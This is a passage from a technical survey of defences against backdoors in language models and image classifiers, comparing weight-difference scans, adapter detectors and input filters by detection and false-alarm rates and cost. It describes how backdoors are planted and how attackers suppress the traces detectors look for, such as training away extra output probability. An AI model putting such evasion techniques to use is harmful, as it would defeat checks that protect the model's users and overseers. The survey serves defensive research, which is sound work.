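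Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's change from the base so that its size was typical of a clean model, and then comparing it with the reference. In the example, multiplying 2.75 by 4 restores the 11, and the difference is 2 again. Rescaling reduced the number of clean models flagged from two of six to none, and the scan still caught every backdoored model in that run of 50 suspects. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

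Rescaling also corrects only the size of the change, but different training data, or a different choice of which weights to train, can alter its direction. A defender who doesn't know how the supplier trained the model would need clean models trained in several ways and a threshold high enough to pass them all.

### Adapters from unfamiliar recipes

Many people share an adapter rather than a complete model. An adapter, usually of a type called LoRA, is a set of small matrices that the user adds to a base model. The adapter is the change in the weights, so a defender does not need to subtract the base model's weights to find it. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change can have.

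Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a simple statistic that perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones. It measures how much the size of the weight change varies across the parts of the model. The adapters were for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the calculation took less than a second. On a version with seven billion parameters, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, and changing the training seed could alter the statistic more than adding the backdoor did.

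When the adapters' rank changed, the statistic was still higher for every backdoored adapter than for every clean one of the same rank, but a threshold set at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's files and choose a threshold to match. The right statistic also depended on the base model. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the original statistic had an ROC-AUC of 0.56, while another measure of the same weight changes perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters, though there were only a few.

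Detectors trained on many labelled adapters face the same difficulty. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) summarises the change in each attention head by its singular values, which measure how strongly the change acts in its main directions. The researchers expect these values to differ between clean and backdoored adapters, and they train a classifier on both. The table shows how well it ranked adapters for Llama 2 when they left one kind out of its training.

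| Left out of training | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on a news classifier | 0.91–0.99 |
| One attack on a general assistant | 0.64 |
| One adapter rank, from 8 to 2,048 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LoRA or one of three close relatives | 0.99–1.00 |
| AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training | 0.26 |

When its training data included AdaLoRA adapters, the classifier scored every backdoored AdaLoRA adapter as more suspicious than every clean one. Without those examples, it usually scored the clean adapters as more suspicious. A fine-tuning method missing from the training data can therefore reverse the detector's ranking rather than just add noise to it.

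Evidence on unseen architectures is more limited. Pitzalis and colleagues report ROC-AUCs of at least 0.99 on five base models, but they trained and tested on the same kinds of adapters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of three model families. When Pitzalis and colleagues retested that method on attacks missing from its training data, its average ROC-AUC was 0.47, compared with 0.94 for theirs. Khilar's scan avoids the problem by starting again with clean versions of each new base model, which requires some training but no backdoored examples.

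### Describing what the change does

A defender cannot tell from a score whether an unusual change was intended. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave the language model GPT-6 Astra a statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to do and a one-page list of the tokens that the fine-tuning affected most. A script produced the list by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of the base model and of clean fine-tuned versions. The suspects were small Gemma models that write code. Their main backdoor changed the destination of web requests, for example from "billing.northwind.test" to "billing.northwind.invalid".

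GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. This is much firmer evidence of a low false-alarm rate than Khilar's test on six clean models. When the statement permitted the new destination, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47. A fixed rule applied to the same page also caught 40 backdoored models but flagged 26 of the clean ones. The method was much weaker on changes it was not designed for, and it missed all 12 backdoors that altered one character of the address.

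It also missed all 48 backdoored adapters. These changed only the attention matrices, but the more informative half of the page came from the last feed-forward layer. Comparing outputs worked better. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect on six ordinary tasks without the trigger and listed the tokens that the suspect had made more likely. GPT-6 Astra caught 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters from this list. The backdoor had slightly raised the probability of "invalid" even in normal use. All of Bulut's clean comparison models had the same training settings as the suspects, so the low false-alarm rate might not hold for a supplier that uses different settings.

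An attacker can train away the extra probability that a backdoored model gives the target's words on clean inputs. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, penalised backdoored Qwen models for this extra probability. The penalty pushed the target's words far down the lists produced by comparing outputs, but barely affected the best method of comparing weights. That method translates the main directions of the weight change into words, accounting for how later layers transform those directions. It placed a word naming the backdoor's behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A defender would not know which word to look for, so this is not a detection rate.

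Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method for finding trigger words ranked the trigger as highly in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise, whether or not the phrase affected its answers. Khilar's decoys give some protection against this mistake, but a defender should still test a suspicious word in prompts before rejecting a model.

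### Without the original weights

In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed that someone able to edit a model's weights can plant a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons. They also tested detectors for a defender who has only the suspect model. Without the base model's weights to subtract, these detectors compare the neurons in the last feed-forward layer with one another.

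Each neuron has two sets of weights that read the layer's input and one that writes to its output. The detectors in *Lazare, veni foras* measure five things:

- whether the combined size of the three sets is unusually large or small for the layer;
- whether all three sizes rank near the top or bottom of the layer;
- how large the biggest set of output weights is;
- whether that neuron's two input sets point in the same direction;
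- whether its output strongly favours one particular token.

A classifier combining all five measurements flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The best single measurement, the last in the list, caught 77% of the edited models at the same false-alarm rate. A neuron can be unusual for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and a defender without the original weights cannot check whether it was already unusual.

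The 91.4% also depends on the classifier having been trained on other models edited by the same method. All the edited models, in both training and testing, were variants of just three base models. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that detection of other kinds of edit remains untested.

They also asked two language models to inspect each model directly, without examples of the attack. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models. It wrongly flagged one of 103 clean models and gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models but judged 41% of them clean. It correctly judged 93% of the clean models to be clean.

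Such an edit is easier to recognise when the base model is available, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while this attack makes large changes to a few sets of weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. The comparison also has to cover the right layers. If a supplier had fine-tuned the whole model as well, Khilar's scan would examine only the early layers and miss an edit confined to the last one.

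## Studies that ran several defences on the same backdoors

Researchers usually compare a new input filter with other filters, and a new model inspection method with other inspection methods. A few studies have run a wider range of defences on the same backdoored models.

### OpenBackdoor and CUBE

Cui, Yuan and colleagues released OpenBackdoor, a toolkit with 12 attacks and five defences for text classifiers, in their 2022 paper *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. They ran ONION, STRIP and RAP on BERT models that classify SST-2 film reviews. The table shows attack success after filtering, in per cent. The last column shows each filter's effect on the accuracy of a model without a backdoor.

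| Filter | Rare word | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Writing style | Accuracy without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 86 | 77 | 91 |
| ONION | 21 | 96 | 93 | 83 | 87 |
| STRIP | 94 | 97 | 86 | 78 | 91 |
| RAP | 91 | 46 | 32 | 52 | 46 |

ONION stopped only the rare-word trigger. RAP did better against the other triggers, and it kept clean accuracy at 89% against the sentence-structure trigger. But on the model without a backdoor, RAP rejected so many clean reviews that accuracy halved, and a user doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor or which trigger it uses.

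Cui and colleagues also measured perplexity. The rare-word trigger raised it by 413 on average and the style trigger by 228, so checking the perplexity of the whole text might have detected the style trigger that ONION missed.

The same study also proposed CUBE, a defence for a user who has the poisoned training data. CUBE trains a model on the suspect data and records the model's internal representation of each example. It compresses these representations to ten dimensions, groups them into clusters, and keeps only the largest cluster for each label. The user then trains a new model on the remaining examples. This works if poisoned examples cluster together and are outnumbered by normal ones.

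CUBE reduced attack success to 16% for the rare word, 24% for the inserted sentence, 46% for sentence structure and 22% for style. Removing exactly the poisoned examples, possible only for someone who already knows which they are, gave 12%, 15%, 32% and 29%. CUBE therefore came close to the best possible result, and its lower figure for style is probably chance variation between training runs. None of the other methods that Cui and colleagues used to clean the training data, including ONION, STRIP and RAP, reduced the success of the structure or style triggers. CUBE needs the training data, so it cannot help someone who downloads only the finished model.

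### DAN: measuring distance inside the model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, used internal representations to filter inputs to a finished model. Their method, DAN, needs a small set of clean, labelled texts. For each layer $i$ of the model, the user computes the average representation $c_i^j$ of each class $j$, and a matrix $\Sigma_i$ that describes how clean texts vary around these averages. The distance of a new text $x$, with representation $f_i(x)$, is

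$$M_i(x)=\min_j\,(f_i(x)-c_i^j)^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(f_i(x)-c_i^j)$$

The score is the largest distance in any layer, after adjusting for what is normal in that layer:

$$S(x)=\max_i\frac{M_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances for clean texts that the user held back from the first step. Suppose the distances for clean texts have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in layer 6, and a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in layer 12. A text with distances of 22 and 110 is 6 standard deviations above the mean in layer 6 and 0.5 above it in layer 12, so its score is 6.

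DAN checks every layer because different attacks are detectable in different layers. In a BERT model with the RIPPLES backdoor, distances in layer 6 separated triggered from clean reviews with an ROC-AUC of 0.99, while distances in the last layer scored 0.52, little better than guessing. With an ordinary rare-word backdoor, the last layer separated them almost perfectly, and the first three layers barely separated them.

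The next table gives average miss rates, in per cent, over five or six attacks. Chen and colleagues set each filter's threshold to flag 5% of the clean validation texts. (Their paper gives ONION's average on the Yelp models as 57, but the five results behind it average 45.)

| Models | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77 | 40 | 9 | 0.5 |
| IMDB | 27 | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| Twitter | 37 | 68 | 19 | 9 |
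| Backdoored on Yelp, then fine-tuned on clean SST-2 | 77 | 45 | 79 | 0 |
| DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT | 90 | 36 | 25 | 10 |

DAN flagged slightly more clean texts than RAP on some datasets (6.0% against 4.9% on SST-2), but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in misses. DAN also needs only one pass through the model, although the user must be able to read the model's internal activity. Its worst result was on DeBERTa, where it missed 45% of reviews with an inserted sentence. All the attacks in the table insert words or sentences, so the table doesn't show whether DAN detects triggers based on sentence structure or style. CUBE's results suggest that internal representations can reveal those triggers too.

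The two 2022 studies both tested defences on SST-2 with BERT, and most of their results are similar. With a rare-word trigger, 21% of attacks got past ONION in one study and 17% in the other, while 94% and 98% got past STRIP. But RAP let through 91% of rare-word attacks in Cui and colleagues' tests and only 0.6% in Chen and colleagues'. With inserted sentences as the trigger, the RAP results were again similar, at 46% and 44%. The teams presumably set RAP up differently, and reading only one of the studies could give the wrong idea of how reliable RAP is.

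Neither team tested inspectors. Chen and colleagues considered trigger inversion too expensive for users with limited resources and large models.

### Defences for models that write text

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven defences on Llama 2 chat models with seven billion parameters. Five attacks planted two kinds of backdoor. One made the model refuse harmless requests with a set phrase, and the other made it comply with harmful ones. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, for six of the defences.

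| Defence | Forced refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 84 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 38 | 84 |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 82 | 83 |
| Pruning (removing some weights) | 27 | 86 |
| Changing how the model picks words | 18 | 84 |
| CROW (fine-tuning for consistency between layers) | 5 | 86 |
| CleanGen | 0.1 | 42 |

Five of the six defences had essentially no effect on harmful compliance. The paper's table of defences makes them appear to cut attack success by 10 to 13 points, because it lists the success rate without a defence as 96%. That column repeats the results for a different task, sentiment classification. The right baseline is 84%, the average of the paper's earlier results for harmful compliance.

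As the suspect model writes, CleanGen compares its probability for each word with that of a second model, which must not have the same backdoor. It replaces words to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability. With CleanGen, the backdoored models still complied with 42% of harmful requests containing the trigger, but they had complied with 33% even without the trigger, so CleanGen removed about four-fifths of the trigger's effect.

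Forced refusal is probably easier to stop because the target is always the same phrase, while each harmful request needs a different answer. Another reason, suggested by Li and colleagues, is that fine-tuning may weaken the model's safety training. The seventh defence, a language model that judged whether prompts looked suspicious, had difficulty detecting the triggers for forced refusal. None of the seven defences was a perplexity filter or used trigger inversion.

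ConfGuard also monitors the model's output. Wang and colleagues tested it alongside three other defences on five attacks and three models. They noticed that a backdoored model generates its target text with unusually high and steady confidence in every token. Flagging this pattern gave near-perfect detection with very little delay. BAIT exploits the same tendency to reproduce a planted text, so ConfGuard may share its weakness against backdoors that change the model's behaviour without making it produce a fixed text.

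*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) compared its own defence for AI agents, ReAgent, with rephrasing, pruning and a consistency check on outputs. ReAgent looks for signs of a backdoor in the agent's plans and actions. The paper also tested ONION, which easily detected the trigger "cf" but was ineffective when the trigger was a word that belongs in the task, such as ".txt" in a request about files or "update" in one about a database.

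### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences for image classifiers. It ran 11,492 tests, each pairing one attack with one defence, across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates. These tests covered a little over a fifth of the 51,200 possible combinations.

Of the 32 defences, 18 work on a finished model, six act on inputs while the model is in use, five clean the training data beforehand and three change how training works. STRIP appears twice, once as an input filter and once as a way to clean training data. Neural Cleanse is among the 18, but most of that group repair a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. This kind of study works well for finding which repair method removes the most backdoors, or which filter catches the most triggers. Comparing a repair method with a filter is harder,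 because the repair method produces a new model and the filter produces a list of suspicious inputs.

### Fidelity in the TrojAI mitigation contests

TrojAI's contests for removing backdoors put such different methods on one scale, called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

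A defence that halves the attack success rate (ASR) and keeps 90% of the model's accuracy scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For a model without a backdoor, the organisers set the first factor to 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps.

SRI, a research institute in California, entered a method called PSMA in the June 2024 image contest. PSMA compares the model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 clean reference images. One version rejects suspicious images, while the other corrects the internal activity so that the model still gives the right answer.

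| Method | Attack success left | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The programme also published a lower score for the last method, 0.94 instead of 0.97, and the other columns support it. If attack success and accuracy both started near 100%, correction scores 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 on the backdoored models and 0.98 on the clean ones, which averages 0.94. The same calculation reproduces the 0.79 and the 0.52. The 0.97 may be a mistake, since it is the average of the two accuracy figures, 0.96 and 0.98.

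If half the models are clean, a defence that does nothing averages 0.5, because it scores 0 on the backdoored models and 1 on the clean ones. Pruning did little better than that.

PSMA has features of both families of defence. Like a filter, it checks each image during use, but it has to read the model's activations. Like many weight-analysis detectors, it also has to be trained on other backdoored models. SRI trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors triggered by patches, using both clean and triggered images for each. A buyer would need a similar collection, and PSMA might do worse on triggers unlike those in it. The reference images matter less. The rejecting version was right 90% of the time with 300 reference images and 81% of the time with one. In a separate test of the correcting version, using unrelated images as references raised the remaining attack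 success rate from 18% to 29%.

Language models proved much harder to defend. A leaderboard from late 2024 replaces accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left attack success at 66%. Another entry cut attack success to 41%, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

### A filter and an inspector on the same models

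The closest thing to a direct comparison is an older study, *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which ran both input filters and model inspectors on the same backdoored image classifiers, with ten models for each of eight attacks. The table shows six of the attacks. For two input filters, STRIP and NEO, it gives the share of triggered images caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. NEO covers parts of the image to see whether the prediction changes. For two model inspectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, the table gives the average anomaly index, where anything above 2 counts as suspicious. ABS looks for neurons with an abnormally strong effect on one class.

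| Attack | STRIP | NEO | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch (BadNets) | 7% | 29% | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| Reflection of another image | 34% | 29% | 2.48 | 4.10 |
| Patch made to survive fine-tuning | 91% | 29% | 2.12 | 2.88 |
| Patch made to leave internal activity looking normal | 7% | 28% | 2.67 | 8.45 |
| Patch and model optimised together | 99% | 29% | 1.66 | 3.15 |
| Extra module added to the network | 10% | 64% | 0.04 | – |

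STRIP and Neural Cleanse had nearly opposite strengths. Neural Cleanse detected the ordinary patch more clearly than any other backdoor, while STRIP's results on it were close to guessing. When the attacker optimised the patch and the model together, STRIP caught almost every image with the trigger, but Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor. This makes sense because STRIP easily detects a trigger strong enough to dominate a blended image, while the joint optimisation keeps changes to the model small. Both defences failed on the extra module, which a user could find by checking the network's design.

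STRIP's 7% is surprising because Gao and colleagues found that STRIP caught every triggered CIFAR10 image at a much lower false-alarm rate. Pang and colleagues' patches were only 3 × 3 pixels, so STRIP's blending may have weakened them too much to control the prediction.

These results don't show which approach is better. Pang and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate for the filters but published only average scores for the inspectors, with no rate of false alarms on clean models. The averages can also hide failures. For the patch made to survive fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse averaged 2.12 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so it probably missed some of the ten models. The two kinds of defence also differed in computing time. STRIP took 0.18 seconds per image and Neural Cleanse 1,800 seconds per model, so one inspection took as long as filtering 10,000 images.

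None of the studies described here compares a plain input filter with a model inspector using the same amount of computation or at the same false-alarm rate. Such a comparison would fix the amount of traffic and computation, then count the triggered inputs that still produced the attacker's chosen output and the clean inputs that went unprocessed, which would be all of them if the inspector wrongly rejected the model.

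## False alarms, thresholds and cost in one worked deployment

The importance of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on whether it applies to inputs or models. Suppose a company runs a backdoored image classifier that receives 100,000 requests a day, ten of which contain the trigger. The company could screen the requests with STRIP, or it could have scanned the model before using it. The calculations below combine published error rates and running times with invented traffic figures.

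### One per cent of requests, or one per cent of models

Gao and colleagues give STRIP's average error rates as 1% false alarms and 0.46% misses. In one day, the company would get

- 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms
- 10 × 0.9954 ≈ 10 true alarms

About 99% of the alarms are false, even though STRIP is wrong about only 1% of the inputs. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives intrusion detection as another example. The ten true alarms would not stand out in the daily total, because chance alone makes the number of false alarms vary by about 31 from day to day.

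Most companies with such a filter would have no backdoor in their classifier. If one classifier in 1,000 were backdoored, 1,000 companies with this traffic would together get ten true alarms and about a million false ones a day.

For half the alarms to be true, the company would have to lower the threshold until the false-alarm rate was about 0.01%. Under the normal distribution that Gao and colleagues assume, that threshold is 3.72 standard deviations below the mean. For all five models in their main tests, this is below zero, and entropy cannot be negative. A threshold at the lowest of 2,000 clean scores would do better, but a new clean image would still have a 1 in 2,001 chance of scoring lower, which gives about 50 false alarms a day.

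Now take a scanner that flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, and suppose that one model in 1,000 is backdoored. Out of 100,000 models, it flags 95 of the 100 backdoored ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, or 1.9%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

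$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

| Backdoored models | Precision at 5% false alarms | Precision at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Nobody knows what share of the models that companies download is backdoored, so it is unclear which row applies to them. Researchers often test scanners on sets in which half the models are backdoored, and the row for that share makes a scanner look best.

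A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the precision from 1.9% to 27% if the two scanners made independent mistakes. Their mistakes probably would not be independent, since a clean model that has accidentally learned a trigger-like shortcut could set off both.

A company that inspects a clean model once before buying it has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly rejecting it if the false-alarm rate is 1%. STRIP checks every input, so at the same rate it wrongly flags 1,000 clean inputs a day for as long as the service runs.

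### Thresholds from the model's own clean inputs

STRIP sets a separate threshold for each model, based on that model's scores for clean inputs. Gao and colleagues contrast this with Neural Cleanse, which uses one threshold for every model. Their results support using separate thresholds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold was 0.28 bits for a model trained on small colour photographs and 0.026 bits for one trained on handwritten digits. If the scores follow a normal distribution, applying the first threshold to the second model would flag about 87% of clean digits. Even similar models can need different thresholds. Across five models trained on the same photographs, with the same trigger at different transparencies, the threshold for a 0.5% false-alarm rate ranged from 0.10 to 0.22.

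This approach fails when live traffic differs from the clean samples. If a new camera lowered the average entropy by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to 3.4%, or 3,400 alarms a day. The company would notice the increase and could recalibrate, but if it used live traffic to do so, some of the supposedly clean samples might contain the trigger.

### Thresholds from reference models

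An inspector cannot calibrate on the suspect model in the same way, because it produces only one verdict per model. A common solution is to score other models known to be clean or backdoored.

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested an inspector called MNTD. It trains thousands of small models, some clean and some backdoored, and then trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their outputs. MNTD's code used the median score of the test models as the threshold, which a buyer with one suspect model cannot compute. Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the training models instead. Accuracy was then between 49.8% and 52.5% in all 20 tests, no better than guessing, although MNTD had a good ROC-AUC.

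In one of the tests, the training models had a median score of −4.69 and the test models 15.70, so MNTD presumably flagged nearly every test model. The two groups had been trained differently, the training models with 100 passes through 2% of the data and the test models with four passes through half of it. A change of learning rate was enough to make Khilar's weight scan produce false alarms too.

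Reference models must therefore resemble the suspect model, and there must be enough of them to keep false alarms rare. Khilar's threshold is the highest score among $n$ held-out clean models, so a clean suspect model made in the same way has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of scoring above it. A 5% false-alarm rate requires 19 clean models. Khilar's threshold for the Qwen models uses only one clean model, so a new clean model would have a 50% chance of exceeding it.

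Training the reference models can also take more computing time than the scan justifies. MNTD's 4,096 small models took 14 hours to train, while Qiu and colleagues put fully training a much larger image network at about one hour. Gao and colleagues similarly object that a user who can train reference models might as well train the model they need.

### A fixed cut-off for 43 classes

Neural Cleanse needs no reference models because it compares the classes within one model. It flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2, and this cut-off stays the same however many classes the model has.

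With two classes, the test can never raise an alarm. Qiu and colleagues prove that the index is 0.67 for any two different mask sizes. For example, if the sizes are 20 and 60, the median is 40 and both sizes are 20 away from it, so the median distance is 20. The index is then 20 ÷ (1.4826 × 20) = 0.67.

With many classes the danger is a false alarm. Wang and colleagues justify the cut-off by assuming that mask sizes follow a normal distribution, in which case a class with an index above 2 has "> 95% probability of being an outlier". That reasoning covers one class, while Neural Cleanse tests all of them. A normally distributed value falls more than two standard deviations below the mean 2.3% of the time. If the $K$ classes of a clean model are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

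$$1-(1-0.0228)^K$$

The table also shows how high the cut-off would have to be for only 5% of clean models to raise an alarm.

| Classes | Clean models flagged at a cut-off of 2 | Cut-off for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 65 | 78% | 3.16 |
| 1,283 | Nearly 100% | 3.94 |

With the stricter cut-offs, Neural Cleanse would still catch the backdoored traffic-sign model, whose index was 3.65, but would narrowly miss the backdoored 1,283-class face model, whose index was 3.91.

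The 63% is calculated from the paper's own assumption, not measured, and the assumption is doubtful. Wang and colleagues note that mask sizes are never negative and have an asymmetric distribution. None of the 1,283 classes in their clean face model had an index above 2, which would be practically impossible if the sizes were normally distributed and independent.

Measured false-alarm rates vary widely. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), a cut-off of 2 flagged six of ten clean traffic-sign models with 43 classes. That is close to the 63% the formula predicts, but with only ten models the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Xu and colleagues saw no false alarms from Neural Cleanse on 60 clean ten-class models, where the formula predicts about 12. Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of four deep network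 designs and two datasets. It flagged two of the eight clean models and three of the eight backdoored ones. A cut-off of 2 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular false-alarm rate.

A better test allows for the number of classes. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) fits a distribution to the scores that are unlikely to come from a backdoor, and then asks how surprising the most extreme score would be. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the correction for testing $K$ classes as

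$$p=1-(1-p_{\min})^K$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability found for any class. In a 43-class model, an index of 2 gives $p = 0.63$, which is no reason for alarm, while 3.65 gives about 0.006.

Miller and Kesidis, who worked on the MM-BD detector that Yang's team later improved, use the same general approach. The original paper, *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), computes one score per class and looks for an outlier, so the user needs neither reference models nor clean inputs. The false-alarm rate is correct only if the distribution fitted to the scores is right, and fitting one takes a reasonable number of classes. In a two-class model, leaving out the most suspicious score leaves only one score to fit. CSO-LLM (Li and colleagues) therefore returns to a fixed threshold when there are too few classes.

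Khilar's scan accounts for multiple testing without assuming that the tests are independent. It takes each token's highest score for pairs of clean models as well as for the suspect model, so the comparison already includes the effect of taking the maximum. This again requires reference models.

### What six clean models can show

Neural Cleanse raised no false alarm on the clean counterparts of its six backdoored models. If the true false-alarm rate is $r$, the chance of no alarms among $n$ clean models is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

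$$r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean models, none flagged | Upper 95% limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

With no false alarms among six clean models, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 39%. Two of Wang and colleagues' six are the same network, so the correct limit is 45%. Even that limit holds only if the false-alarm rate is the same for models with 10 classes and models with 2,622. Only one of the clean models had 43 classes, and it would have had a 37% chance of passing even if 63% of such models set off an alarm.

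A low false-alarm rate is much harder to measure for an inspector than for a filter. STRIP can check 2,000 clean images in about 12 seconds. To show that an inspector flags fewer than 1% of clean models, a researcher must scan 299 of them without a false alarm. Training that many models at an hour each takes more than 12 days on one processor, before any scanning.

### Deleting a word and refusing a request

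ONION deletes suspicious words instead of refusing the whole text, so it can tolerate far more false alarms. In Qi and colleagues' test on clean film reviews, it deleted at least one word from 524 of 1,821 reviews, or 29%. A filter that refused those reviews would turn away 29,000 of every 100,000 clean requests. The classifier usually got the altered reviews right, so most of those refusals would have been unnecessary. With deletion, overall accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, or about 900 extra errors per 100,000 requests.

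A refusal is at least visible, so the customer can try again or an employee can look at the input. At a minute each, checking STRIP's 1,000 false alarms takes almost 17 hours of staff time a day. Refusing flagged requests without checking them is worthwhile only if one successful attack does more harm than about 100 wrongly refused requests.

Deleting words needs no staff, but nobody knows which 900 answers it has spoiled. The harm also depends on the text. Losing an adjective rarely changes the verdict on a film, but losing a surname from a contract could matter a great deal. And if the filter doesn't report its deletions, it may block an attack while the company remains unaware that its model has a backdoor.

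Users of inspectors can similarly either reject a flagged model or repair it. With the scanner described earlier, a marketplace that rejected every flagged model would turn away about 53 clean models for each backdoored one it caught. Repair can do much less harm, since retraining the 1,283-class face model against its wrongly flagged classes barely affected its accuracy.

### Ten minutes a day, or five hours once

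STRIP's cost grows with traffic. At 6.125 ms per check, 100,000 requests take about ten minutes of computing a day. Neural Cleanse took 5.2 hours to scan the 1,283-class face model, but a user pays that only once per model. Dividing one by the other gives a break-even point:

$$\frac{5.2\times 3{,}600\ \text{s}}{0.006125\ \text{s}}\approx 3.1\ \text{million requests}$$

The company would reach that number in a month. The comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues timed STRIP on a small traffic-sign network and a different graphics processor. The table uses their figure of 6.125 ms for every model, although a check on a face model would take longer.

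| Neural Cleanse scan | Time | Equivalent STRIP checks | Days of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | About 10 minutes | 98,000 | 1 |
| Faces, 1,283 classes, stopping early | 1.3 hours | 760,000 | 8 |
| Faces, 1,283 classes, full scan | 5.2 hours | 3.1 million | 31 |
| Faces, 2,622 classes | Up to 17 days | 240 million | 2,400 |

The traffic-sign row gives the fairest comparison because both methods ran on the same kind of images. At the TrojanZoo study's ratio of 10,000 STRIP checks to one inspection, the break-even point would come after less than two and a half hours of traffic.

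The 6.125 ms was also measured with ten blends per image, while the main accuracy tests used 100. If the time grew in proportion to the number of blends, the break-even point for the full face scan would fall to about 300,000 requests.

The filter is a better fit for a model that is updated often, because every new version would need another scan. Inspection with reference models becomes more practical when there are many similar models to scan. MNTD's preparation takes 14 hours, which is a lot for a single buyer but less than a minute per model for a marketplace that scans 1,000 models of the same kind.

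Computing is probably the smaller expense for this company, because ten minutes of processor time a day costs far less than 17 hours of staff time spent on false alarms.

### What ROC-AUC leaves out

ROC-AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no user would choose. Consider two hypothetical scanners, both with an ROC-AUC of 0.90. Scanner A scores 80% of backdoored models above every clean model and places the other 20% at random among the clean models. Scanner B places every backdoored model at random among the highest-scoring 20% of clean models.

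| False-alarm rate | Detected by A | Detected by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

A buyer who can tolerate only a few false alarms needs A, but one who is able to examine a fifth of all clean models would prefer B.

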